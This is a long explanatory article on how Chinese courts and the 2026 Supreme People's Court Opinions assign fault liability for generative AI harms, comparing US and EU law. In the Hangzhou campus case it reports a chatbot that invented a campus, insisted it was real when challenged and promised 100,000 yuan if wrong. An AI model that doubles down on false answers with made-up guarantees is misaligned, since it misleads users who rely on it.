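# What early Chinese court rulings on generative AI say about developers' duties

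## Chinese courts, fault liability and the rules on generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Since 2022, people and companies in China have gone to court over its output, including copies of voices and faces, drawings of characters owned by others, false statements and wrong answers. China has no general AI statute, so judges have decided these disputes under existing law, mainly the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021.

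The main question in most of the rulings is what a company must do so that harm from its model is not the company's fault. The law expects anyone whose activity may harm others to take certain precautions. This is called a duty of care, and anyone who falls short of it is at fault. The company may be a developer, which trains or adapts a model, or a service provider, which offers a generative AI service to users whether or not it trained the model. Many companies are both.

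On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, gave judges common guidance on AI disputes in 24 articles, numbered Fafa (2026) No. 10 and referred to here as the 2026 Opinions. The Opinions built on several years of trial-court rulings, and their authority depends on how Chinese courts guide one another.

### The courts and the weight of their rulings

Three specialised internet courts heard many of the early cases. The Hangzhou court opened in 2017, and the Beijing and Guangzhou courts followed in 2018. They are trial courts for disputes that arise online, they conduct most of their procedure over the internet, and a losing party can appeal to a higher court. *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion* (Cao, 2025) reported that the Beijing court alone had concluded more than 245,000 cases by September 2025, and that the number of AI disputes was growing quickly.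 According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons' survey of AI law, *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), the first Chinese judgment on whether copyright protects AI output came from Beijing, and the first on whether a service provider is liable for infringing output came from Guangzhou.

Published accounts of these cases mostly omit the parties' full names. In the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of the court's AI cases, a dispute over an AI-generated picture is listed as "Li XX against Liu XX". Companies are identified by a letter or as "a certain technology company". Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on online publication, courts must delete personal details such as addresses and identity numbers, and editors of case summaries usually remove names too. This protects privacy without losing legal content, since the summaries are meant to teach a rule, but it makes it hard for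 outsiders to find out which product a court was considering.

A Chinese judgment binds only the parties to it. Statutes are the source of law, and a judge in Chengdu is free to depart from a Hangzhou ruling on chatbots. To keep the courts consistent, the Supreme People's Court relies on several kinds of document, some much more binding than others.

Judicial interpretations have the most authority. They are general rules on how to apply a statute, and courts apply them much as they apply the statute itself. Susan Finder, a longtime observer of the Supreme People's Court, writes in *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law* (Supreme People's Court Monitor) that they draw on many earlier cases without being tied to any one of them. It is unclear how far they bind anyone outside the court system. A commission of the national legislature reviews them and may require changes.

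A guiding case is a judgment that the Supreme People's Court selects and republishes with a statement of the rule it illustrates. Judges deciding similar cases should refer to that rule and may cite it in their reasoning, but they must still base their decisions on a statute.

Typical cases are looser and far more numerous, and any court can issue a set. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* (2025) describes them as authoritative guidance without the binding force of common-law precedent. Their weight depends largely on which court selected them. The Beijing Internet Court's own collection shows how one trial court thinks, whereas the Supreme People's Court put a Beijing ruling on a cloned voice into a national set in May 2025. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) compares that step to a US court marking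 a decision as precedential. The comparison helps explain the intent but overstates the effect, because a lower court in China may still depart from a typical case. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, favours typical cases because they are quicker to produce. Supreme People's Court Monitor quotes him as saying that interpretations and normative documents take longer to write, and it counts nearly two dozen sets of typical cases in the last two months of 2025.

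The 2026 Opinions are a policy document. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Opinions create no new law but guide courts in applying existing law, and that they have considerable practical authority. A judge must therefore still base a decision on the Civil Code or another statute. But the 2026 Opinions set out how the top court reads those statutes, and a judge who ignores that reading risks reversal on appeal. For a company, they carry less weight than a judicial interpretation but much more than anything a single Internet Court has published.

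### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

Most of the rulings are based on Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable in tort if they infringe another's civil rights or interests through fault and thereby cause damage. Tort is the branch of law that lets a victim claim a remedy for a civil wrong. Lawyers usually divide the claim into four elements, all of which the claimant must prove: a wrongful act, fault, harm and causation.

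Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an examination deadline, gets the wrong date and misses the examination. The wrongful act would have to infringe an interest that the law protects, and it is not obvious that anyone has a protected interest in a correct answer from a chatbot. The harm might be a lost fee or a lost year. Causation fails if the student had seen the right date elsewhere and ignored it. Even if there is a wrongful act that caused harm, the company is liable only if it was also at fault. A false date does not prove fault by itself, and the court considers what the company did to make answers accurate and what it told users about the likelihood of error. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a broadly similar claim over wrong information about a university campus. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that neither side appealed.

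Fault liability is the default, and the Civil Code allows two departures from it. Under presumed fault, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, which has to show that it was careful. The Personal Information Protection Law has such a rule for companies that handle personal data. Under strict liability, being careful is no defence. The standard example is a manufacturer that has to pay for an injury caused by its defective product. Zhao stresses that each departure applies only where a law specifically provides for it, so a judge cannot impose strict liability on a chatbot merely because chatbots seem dangerous.

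The practical difference is mostly in what a user has to prove. To show that a company was careless, a user needs to know something about how the company trained, tested and filtered its model, and the company holds nearly all of that information.

### The notice rule and the red-flag rule

The Civil Code has more specific rules about what care requires of online services. Chinese lawmakers wrote these rules with ordinary websites in mind, and the rules are easiest to understand in that setting.

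Suppose a user of a restaurant-review site posts a photograph of a restaurant owner with the false claim that he is a convicted fraudster. The site did not write the post and has no general obligation to read every post in advance. The owner complains, giving his real identity and some initial evidence that the claim is false. Under the notice rule in Article 1195, the site must promptly forward the complaint to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the post or blocking access to it. If it leaves the post up for two months, it becomes liable together with the user for the additional harm caused by the delay.

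Under Article 1197, a provider that knows or should know of an infringement has to act even if nobody complains. If it does nothing, it shares liability with the user. This is called the red-flag rule because the infringement is thought of as being as conspicuous as a red flag. It covers, for example, a site whose own editors see an infringing post, notice that it draws visitors and pin it to the front page.

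This scheme does not fit generative models well. Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), points out that a website stores what users upload, while a model composes the offending content as it responds. There is no stored page to delete and no link for the victim to supply. Article 7 of the 2026 Opinions adapts the notice rule to this difference. The Opinions contain no article on red flags, but the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee did not rule out using Article 1197 against AI companies that overlook obvious infringements, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court system's newspaper, People's Court Daily. Companies that wait for a complaint before acting therefore risk liability.

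### The Interim Measures

Companies had detailed obligations before any of this guidance existed. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there.

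A service provider must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. It must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable, label generated images and video, and run a channel for complaints. When it discovers unlawful content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the regulator. A service that could sway public opinion also needs a security assessment and must file details of its algorithm.

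These are regulatory duties. If a provider breaks them, the regulator can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. The Measures do not set out when an injured person receives compensation or how much, and a claimant still has to prove a case under the Civil Code.

Liang describes the courts' fault-based approach as aligned with the Interim Measures. The Measures list precautions that a judge can use to decide what a careful provider would have done. Breach of a listed duty is likely to count heavily against a provider. Compliance is good evidence of care, but no rule makes it conclusive. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* reports that the Hangzhou court also took from the Measures the idea that a chatbot is a service. This mattered in choosing between fault and product liability.

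### Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions

The Supreme People's Court set up a drafting group in 2025. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters reviewed the AI questions that judges had submitted to the courts' internal advice platform, the rulings in the national case database, and foreign legislation and cases. They then consulted local courts, industry, scholars and government departments. Finder notes in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship* (2026) that they did not consult the general public. She also explains that the court did not use a judicial interpretation because these are slow to write and should last for years, which makes them a poor fit for a fast-moving technology.

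The adjudication committee reviewed the draft line by line and had the drafters add material on digital replicas of the dead and on AI-assisted crime. The Opinions do not address whether copyright protects AI output or how to treat training on copyrighted works without permission, because there was no consensus on either question. They took effect the day they were released. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reported in June that the State Council, China's cabinet, was working on comprehensive AI legislation, which may supersede the Opinions.

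Article 3 comes first among the provisions on liability, and the full text is in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). It directs courts to apply the existing statutes, among them the Civil Code and the laws on personal information, product quality and road traffic. Where no law clearly provides for strict liability or presumed fault, courts must use the fault principle in Article 1165(1). In deciding whether a party was at fault, and how badly, they are to weigh together:

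- the specific setting in which the AI operates
- how autonomous it is
- how transparent the technology and the related information are
- the potential risks and how far their effects could reach
- the measures that developers, providers and similar parties took to prevent and reduce infringements, and what was technically possible
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm that an infringing use might cause

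The list is open-ended, and Article 3 does not rank the factors. The fifth is the closest the Opinions come to a general definition of reasonable safeguards. It refers to technical possibility, so the standard will rise as tools improve. A filter that no provider could have built in 2023 may be an ordinary precaution a few years later. Sun reads the Opinions to mean that providers of medical or financial AI owe more care than others, though their liability still depends on fault.

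*人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, a Chinese article on liability under a future AI law, had instead recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, a presumption of fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault liability for the rest. It argued that victims of high-risk systems would otherwise go without full compensation and that the risks of the technology should be spread fairly. Xu (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, objected that risk tiers come from the EU's scheme for regulating AI and belong in administrative law. Xu thinks tort law should start from the kind of right infringed. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, likewise argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability.

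The Supreme People's Court chose fault liability, mainly for reasons of industrial policy. According to Zhao, it wanted to avoid excessive liability while the technology and the industry are young. Zhang Jun had made the same point in March, when he spoke of a "margin for error" in innovation in his annual report (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). Fault liability addresses the scholars' worry about deterring developers better than their worry about victims, who still have to prove that a company was careless without access to its internal workings. The Opinions address part of this problem through separate rules on evidence.

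The law professor Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, welcomes the document but thinks the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply. The criticism is fair because two judges could weigh the same six factors on the same facts and reach opposite results. For now, companies have to look at decided cases to learn what is expected of them.

### How US and EU law reach the same questions

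In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case. The nearest equivalent of Article 1165(1) is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm. A jury often decides whether the defendant behaved reasonably. Rulings of higher courts bind the courts below them, so an appeal decision on a chatbot can settle a point in one state and leave it open in another. Zhao observes that no nationwide tort standard for AI exists. As an example of the case-by-case method, she cites a California jury's finding in March 2026 that Meta was negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. That case concerned social media, but it shows a jury treating software design as a matter of ordinary care. Federal statutes also apply to some claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency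 Act protects online services from most liability for what other people post, but lawyers disagree about whether it protects a company whose own model generated the text. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 sets out a notice-and-takedown procedure similar to China's notice rule.

The European Union relies more on legislation. Its AI Act places duties on companies according to the risk of the system, and regulators enforce them with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that the duties for high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement will not apply until December 2027. Like China's Interim Measures, the Act gives injured people no general right to compensation. They can seek it under a member state's tort law, which usually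 requires fault, or under EU product liability law, which does not. A revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025, so claimants in Germany and France may face different rules of proof over the same model.

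## Who owes the duty: developers, service providers, open-source authors and users

Harm from a generative AI product often involves several parties. One company trains a model, another builds an app on it, and a customer types a request into the app. A court then has to decide which precautions each of them should have taken.

The 2026 Opinions refer to four roles. Developers choose the training data and build the first safeguards into a model. Service providers control the filters, user accounts and complaint channel. Open-source authors publish code or model files that anyone can download, run and change. Users make the requests and decide what to do with the results. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong follow a model AI law in defining a user as a person or organisation that uses AI in line with its functions and purpose. They point out that users have real control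 because they write the prompts, adjust the settings and choose where to apply the output.

A company that buys its model from another company still has the duties of a service provider. In an early copyright case in Guangzhou, the court held a provider liable even though it had not trained the model behind its service.

### Matching duty to control

Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court division that handles intellectual property, set out the general principle while speaking about copyright when the court released the Opinions. He said that a company cannot escape liability by pointing out that AI generated the offending content, and that courts should match each party's liability to its ability to control the outcome and its duty of care. 程 (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, takes this to mean that whoever can control a risk must guard against it.

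Under Article 2 of the Opinions, courts should take a similar approach to AI disputes in general and divide liability reasonably among developers, providers and users. In doing so, they should consider how general models differ from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones, in how they work, how far their risks spread and how much control anyone has over them.

A general model can draft a contract, a poem or a threatening letter, and its developer cannot foresee every use. The developer of a model that reads chest X-rays knows who will use it and the harm a missed tumour would cause, so a court can reasonably expect the developer to test for that error. But a general model may reach hundreds of millions of people, so a missing safeguard does damage on a much larger scale. Article 2 does not settle how a judge should weigh foreseeability against reach.

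People use a closed model through the company's own servers, where the company can block a prompt, suspend an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. An open model runs on other people's machines, so its author cannot recall the copies, and a competent user can remove the safeguards. This lack of control after release is a reason to hold the author liable for less, but also to expect more care before release, while the author still decides what to publish.

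A provider's control also changes with time. According to 程, Zhou Jiahai, head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, gave this as the reason for the notice rule. Output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt, and a provider cannot predict every prompt or check every piece of output. Once a victim has complained about particular content, however, the provider can and should act.

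### The exemption for free open-source modules

The rule on open source is one of five articles on intellectual property (Articles 12 to 16). It has two parts, both quoted in full in *最高院出台新规* by the lawyer You Yunting (2026). The first part applies to open-source software in general. Courts must consider the type of licence, its restrictions on use, the author's safety and compliance measures, and how much the author disclosed. They should then give authors and distributors an "appropriate" exemption from liability. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor interviewed in Guangming Online's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026), reads these factors as a test of whether the author took reasonable care.

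The second part is more specific. A court may find an author not liable at all if:

- the author provided the material free of charge and as open source
- the material consists of some of the code modules needed to develop AI software
- the author publicly explained its functions and safety risks
- the infringement resulted from someone else's use of the module

In a published commentary, reported by 安 (2026) in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, the drafters reasoned that free-software authors earn nothing from licensing their work and generally have little control over what others do with it, so they should owe a lower duty of care than those who distribute open-source software commercially. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University made much the same case in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), adding that open source helps the whole field to develop. However, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on reforming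 product liability for AI, concluded that a separate open-source defence was unnecessary.

The argument from control is sound for a small component with many uses but weaker for a complete model, because a large company that gives its model away may still profit by selling hosting or attracting customers to its other products. The exemption's wording also fits a complete model badly, since the Supreme People's Court wrote of "some" of the code modules needed for development, and a finished model that anyone can run is arguably more than that. The model's developer could still ask for a partial exemption under the first part of the rule.

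Disclosure is the condition most open-source authors can do something about. In You's review of the licences for four leading Chinese open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 had short standard licences in which the developer gives no warranty and accepts no responsibility for how people use the software. Qwen3.8-27B had a longer licence, Apache 2.0, with three disclaimers. He found no description of functions or safety risks in any of the four. He argues that a disclaimer is no substitute for disclosure, which means telling people, for example, that the model hallucinates or that someone could use it for deepfakes. He proposes that licences set out the intended uses, known limits, prohibited uses and a channel for reporting flaws.

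You is right about disclaimers, but his survey doesn't show that the four developers would lose the exemption. The rule requires a public explanation but doesn't specify where it must appear. Developers often describe a model's limits in a technical report or on its download page, and a court could accept either.

### A hard example: free voice cloning

Suppose a programmer publishes a free module that copies a voice from ten seconds of audio. The download page explains what the module does and warns that criminals could use it to impersonate people. A fraudster downloads it, clones a student's voice from a video, phones the student's mother pretending to be him and persuades her to transfer 80,000 yuan.

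The fraudster is liable and has committed a crime. The mother will probably never find him, so she sues the programmer. The programmer seems to meet every condition of the exemption. There is some doubt about whether the exemption applies, because the Supreme People's Court put it among the articles on intellectual property, and the mother's claim is about fraud. But the text refers to liability for infringement in general, and the reasons for the exemption apply equally well to her claim.

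This result is uncomfortable because the warning did not help the mother. Disclosure helps careful people further down the chain, such as a company that adds a consent check before building the module into an app, but a fraudster will ignore it. Before release, the programmer could have taken precautions that might have helped the mother, such as adding an inaudible watermark to the cloned speech. The exemption does not require such precautions, but a judge "may" grant it and does not have to. The judge could take their absence into account, since safety measures are among the factors in the first part of the rule.

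Small changes to the facts would weaken the programmer's position. If he charged for the module, he would lose the full exemption. If he put the module on a website where visitors could clone voices, he would be a service provider and would have to respond to complaints. If he advertised it as a way to get past a bank's voice check or helped the fraudster improve the clone, he would be at fault for his own conduct. Article 1169 of the Civil Code makes anyone who helps another person commit a tort jointly liable with that person.

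### The Hangzhou ruling on fake recommendation posts

A ruling that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised in 2026 shows how much a tool's purpose can matter. The claimant ran a well-known social media platform where people recommend products, restaurants and trips. The platform's rules required users to share real experiences. The claimant sued two companies that jointly ran an AI writing tool, available as a website, an app and a mini program inside WeChat.

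The tool was designed and marketed specifically for writing posts for the platform. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* reports that the tool's popular modules offered recommendation posts in the platform's style, travel guides and headlines, under names associated with the platform. The companies advertised copy that matched the platform's tone and was based on a product's features. One click produced a post of several hundred words, which the tool encouraged the customer to publish on the platform.

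The platform alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition. The central question was whether offering a generative AI service aimed at this platform was unfair competition. The court held that the platform had a legally protected competitive interest in the authentic content it had built up over years. It found that the two companies had failed to take reasonable care, both in how they ran the tool and in the purpose it served. It ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) for the platform's losses and reasonable expenses.

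The purpose mattered because it made the harm foreseeable. A general chatbot will also write a glowing review of a hotel the user has never visited, but its provider cannot easily tell that request from an honest traveller's request for help with wording. These companies could foresee the harm without inspecting individual requests, because they had designed and named the modules themselves and knew the tool had no experience of the products it recommended. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted by eHangzhou, sees nothing wrong with using AI to help write advertising copy and objects only to the invented experiences.

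The case is a limited guide for providers, because the claimant was a business protecting a commercial interest and competition law has its own tests. A consumer misled by one of the posts would have to prove a different claim. Still, the court's reasoning fits the principle that duty should match control, since a company that builds a tool for one narrow use can hardly say it did not foresee that use.

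### The Beijing ruling on a user's videos

In March 2026 a Beijing court considered the duty of a user who had made AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died. The videos falsely portrayed the host as an anxious insomniac who relied on alcohol and pills to keep working and was pushed to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation because the videos made it look as if it had overworked the host.

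The agency won, and the court ordered an apology and compensation. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the court held that users must check whether AI-generated content is true and credible before they publish it. The defendant had also broken existing rules by failing to label the videos as AI-generated and to cite sources. Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said that users cannot excuse false or unlawful content by saying that AI made it.

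The labelling duty comes from rules that took effect in September 2025. Service providers must attach visible labels and hidden markers to generated content, platforms must check uploads for the markers, and users must declare their use of AI when they publish the content. A user who does not declare it therefore undermines a precaution the provider has already taken.

Liu and Ma would set the duty to check somewhat lower. They think users should look for obviously unlawful or false content as carefully as a reasonable person of similar occupation and age would. They also argue that users can be expected to foresee errors only if the provider has explained what the system can and cannot do. Organisations that use AI professionally for high-risk purposes would have to do more, such as training staff to supervise the system, monitoring it and keeping logs for at least six months.

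This lower standard makes sense for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. It would have made little difference in the Beijing case, where the user published damaging factual claims about an identifiable person. People who publish such claims without AI are expected to have some basis for them, and the court in effect expected the same of this user.

### One complaint, three possible defendants

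Suppose company A trains a general language model and sells access to it. Company B buys access and sells an app that uses the model to write restaurant and clinic reviews. C, a customer of B, has the app write a review saying that D, a dentist, reuses needles. C knows this is false but posts the review on several sites, and D loses patients.

C is the easiest to hold liable because C chose the target, knew the claim was false and published it. Article 7 of the Opinions expressly makes users liable if they maliciously prompt a model to produce infringing content.

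B's liability depends on what it built and what it knew. If its app only helps people phrase their reviews, B is probably not at fault for the first false post. If B advertises reviews of places the customer has never visited, the Hangzhou reasoning suggests B failed to take care from the start. Once D sends a proper complaint, B must promptly take necessary measures, such as blocking prompts that pair D's name with the accusation. If B does nothing and C generates ten more posts, B is liable too. If the abuse is obvious, the red-flag rule may require B to act even before D complains.

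A is furthest from the harm. It never dealt with C, and D may not know that A exists. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* argues that developers should not be first in line for harm that arises from the use of AI, partly so that victims have a single place to seek a remedy. That seems right for A as long as it trained the model with ordinary safeguards. But A is also a service provider under the Interim Measures, because it supplies generative AI through a programming interface, and it can cut off B's access. If D shows A that B is ignoring complaints, A will find it harder to say that it had no control.

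Different facts would change who owes which duties. If B had trained the model further on hostile reviews, it would also be a developer, responsible for what that training added. If A had released the model free as open source, it could no longer cut off B's access, and it could ask for an exemption. If C had asked an innocent question about D and the model had invented the needles, C would be at fault only for publishing the answer without checking it.

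A court will not necessarily hold every company in such a chain liable. In a case over the cloned voice of a voice actor surnamed Yin, the Beijing Internet Court ordered only two of the five defendants to pay damages.

### Roles in EU and US law

The EU's AI Act defines its roles in advance. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Company A would be the provider of a general-purpose model and would have to give B information about the model's capabilities and limits. B would be the provider of the app, although in ordinary English it is deploying A's model. C would be a deployer if C ran a rival clinic and used the app for business, but would have no role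 under the Act if C were a private individual acting on a personal grudge.

Liu and Ma think the EU AI Act goes too far in leaving out private users, because ordinary people cause much of the harm from deepfakes, but they would copy its rule that deployers must disclose deepfakes. Their criticism has less force on compensation, since a victim could still sue the user under national tort law.

The AI Act also exempts providers of free open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption is regulatory and does not determine who compensates a victim. The revised Product Liability Directive is closer to the Chinese exemption. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, whereas Chinese courts look at whether the author disclosed the risks.

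US law has no general list of AI roles, so courts look at what each company did. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. She also sued Google, alleging that the app's underlying technology came from Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against Google to proceed. One of them relied on the law on component parts. Under that law, a supplier can be liable if its component is defective, or if it substantially participated in building the component into a product and that participation made the product defective. The judge found that the mother had alleged enough participation. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered whether the allegations were true.

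A federal judge in California made a similar distinction in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software. In July 2024 the judge let a rejected job applicant pursue discrimination claims against the software company as an agent of the employers that used its product. The applicant had alleged that the employers handed the job of screening out candidates to the software.

Under this approach, company A would have a good defence if it sold B the same access it sells everyone else, but a much weaker one if its engineers had helped B design the review app.

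## Inaccurate answers: warnings and ordinary accuracy measures

China's first ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Liang v. a technology company*, the campus case mentioned earlier. The Hangzhou Internet Court decided it in December 2025 and published a summary on 29 December. CTILS noted in February that the court had not released the judgment itself, so outsiders know the reasoning from the summary and the judges' comments to the press.

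### The invented campus

The defendant had trained its own language model and offered it to the public as a general chatbot app for writing text and finding information. Liang registered in March 2025 and accepted the user agreement. 环球网's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元* (2026) describes him as the older brother of a student taking the university entrance examination. On 29 June he asked the app about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, and the answer described a campus that did not exist.

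Liang called the app a liar. It generated another reply, which said the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. He then pasted in the admissions information from the college's website. According to People's Court Daily, the app only then generated a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

He did so on 25 July, claiming 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the company had to honour the promise. The company answered that a model's output was not its developer's commitment, that the company had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing.

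### Why the promise did not bind the company

Liang's argument about the promise depended on what Chinese law calls a declaration of intent. This is an outward expression, such as signing an order form, by which someone takes on a legal obligation. The court found no such declaration by either the AI or the company, for four reasons:

- AI has no legal personality under the Civil Code, which recognises only human beings, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. It therefore cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
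- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own terms.
- Neither social attitudes nor business custom made it reasonable for Liang to rely on a promise that the model had generated at random.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to honour whatever the model generated.

The chatbot's lack of legal personality mattered less than the fact that this company had not set it up to make offers and that users had no good reason to think otherwise. A vending machine has no legal personality either, but its owner must still supply what a customer buys.

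The result could therefore differ for a customer-service bot. According to the news site 环球网, the judges cautioned that output may bind a provider in settings like this, where users can reasonably rely on it. If a shop's bot confirms a refund, the customer can fairly assume that the shop set it up to handle refunds.

Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a case that would be closer, in which an AI app offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poems and proposed a date for signing the contract. His reliance looks more understandable than Liang's, since Liang already knew the app he was using had given him false information. But the guard would still need evidence that the company had done something to make the offer look like the company's own.

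### Why the court required fault

Without a binding promise, Liang had to show that the wrong information was a tort. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so it applied fault liability.

It gave four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard for an inspector to apply. The information it generates does not normally create the high danger that the Civil Code treats more strictly. The provider cannot adequately foresee or control that information. And strict liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

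Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, added in a comment for People's Court Daily that a traditional product has a fixed form, function and range of risks. A chatbot generates a new answer to each open-ended request, and nobody can fully reproduce that answer.

The argument about quality standards is convincing for a chatbot that will discuss anything, but much weaker for an app sold only to calculate insulin doses, which an inspector could test against known correct doses. The industrial-policy argument also has little to do with whether something is a product, a question that other legal systems answer differently. On fault, however, the court's default matches the national position that the 2026 Opinions adopted nine months later.

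### Purely economic loss

Liang claimed that the error had caused a missed chance to apply, and that he had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his rights. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning that the claimant has lost money although nobody has injured him, damaged his property or infringed another right that everyone must respect, such as the right to reputation.

Tort law protects those rights more strongly than it protects money alone. If a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, the injury itself suggests that the driver acted wrongfully. If the driver hits a pylon and cuts off a town's electricity, hundreds of businesses may lose a day's sales, and many legal systems hesitate to make the driver pay them all.

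The Hangzhou court therefore refused to infer a wrongful act from the loss that Liang alleged. Both wrongfulness and fault depended on whether the company had breached a duty of care, so most of the case concerned which precautions against wrong answers a chatbot provider owes its users.

The court described this duty as adjustable because the technology is developing quickly and people use it in many settings. It relied on dynamic systems theory, which the Austrian jurist Walter Wilburg developed in the 1940s. A judge who uses this theory weighs several factors together, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On that basis, the court set out three levels of duty, covering prohibited content, warnings and accuracy.

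### Prohibited content

Providers must strictly review output for toxic, harmful or illegal content. The Interim Measures list the main types, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. The list does not include false information about a nonexistent campus, so the company did not have to show that it had screened for that kind of error.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained the difference in People's Court Daily by distinguishing duties of result from duties of means. A duty of result requires achieving an outcome, such as delivering a parcel, while a duty of means requires a proper effort, such as a doctor treating a patient competently without guaranteeing a cure. In Cheng's view, a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates prohibited content, but it has only a duty of means for accuracy. What that duty requires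 depends on the available technology, the effect the content may have and other factors.

This seems to go further than the court did. A provider could fulfil its duty to review strictly and still miss a cleverly disguised request. Treating every miss as fault would come close to the strict liability that the court had just rejected.

The boundary between the two kinds of duty could also be hard to draw. The list in the Interim Measures ends with false and harmful information that other laws prohibit. That probably covers a fabricated earthquake alert but not a wrong bus timetable, and many false statements fall between the two.

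### Warnings

Providers must also make sure that users can understand the system's limits. According to CTILS, they must display a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated and may be inaccurate. When someone asks a professional question that affects personal safety or property, the provider must also give an explicit warning at a suitable time and place.

The court was satisfied with the notices the company had placed on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently on the chat screen. A Xinhua report in 浙江法治报 (2026) quotes one notice, which said the content was for reference only and asked users to check it carefully.

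The notice on the chat screen is the best of this evidence, since few people read user agreements and a welcome page soon disappears. But users saw the same notice whether they asked for a poem or for help with a university application. Choosing a college is a major decision for most families, so the court could have asked for a more specific warning. A general notice may also achieve little when the reply beside it offers 100,000 yuan if the information is wrong. Liang did check, but a more trusting user might have taken the offer as a sign that checking was unnecessary.

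### Ordinary accuracy measures

The court read the accuracy rule in the Interim Measures as a rule about conduct, so the company did not have to guarantee correct answers. The court also accepted that the company was technically unable to check every answer.

The court required the company to use standard industry technical measures so that the service was about as reliable as the market average. According to 浙江法治报, Xiao described the test as whether the developer used measures that are both common in the industry and proven to work.

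The court's example was retrieval-augmented generation. A language model normally writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from patterns it learned in training. It does this without looking anything up, so it can produce a plausible but nonexistent campus as easily as a real one. With retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a database or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. Errors still occur because the search may miss the right page, the page may be out of date, or the model's answer may not match the page.

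The company proved that it used this technique and several layers of security and reliability safeguards. It had also completed the national filing and security assessment. The court noted that the service was a conventional one for writing and finding information.

The filing is weak evidence of accuracy because the filing process mainly concerns security and prohibited content. The company's evidence about retrieval is better, but the app generated a correct reply once Liang had pasted in the college's own admissions information, the kind of material retrieval is meant to supply. This suggests that retrieval either did not run or did not work in his conversation.

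The published reasoning focuses on whether the company had the safeguard rather than on why it failed. That fits a duty of means, since a careful provider's safeguards will sometimes fail. But a court cannot tell a good retrieval system from one that exists in name only without asking how often each fails.

Retrieval is also only one way to reduce errors. An industry source told Xinhua that in one test, harmful output rose 11.2% when only 0.01% of the training text was false. A developer's choice of training data may therefore matter as much as anything it adds to the finished app.

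### Why Liang would have lost anyway

Liang produced no evidence that anyone had missed an application or that he had lost money. The court also found no causation. It applied the adequate causation test, under which conduct of this kind must ordinarily lead to harm of this kind, and concluded that the false information had not materially affected any decision about where to apply. Liang had, after all, found the error before he finished the conversation.

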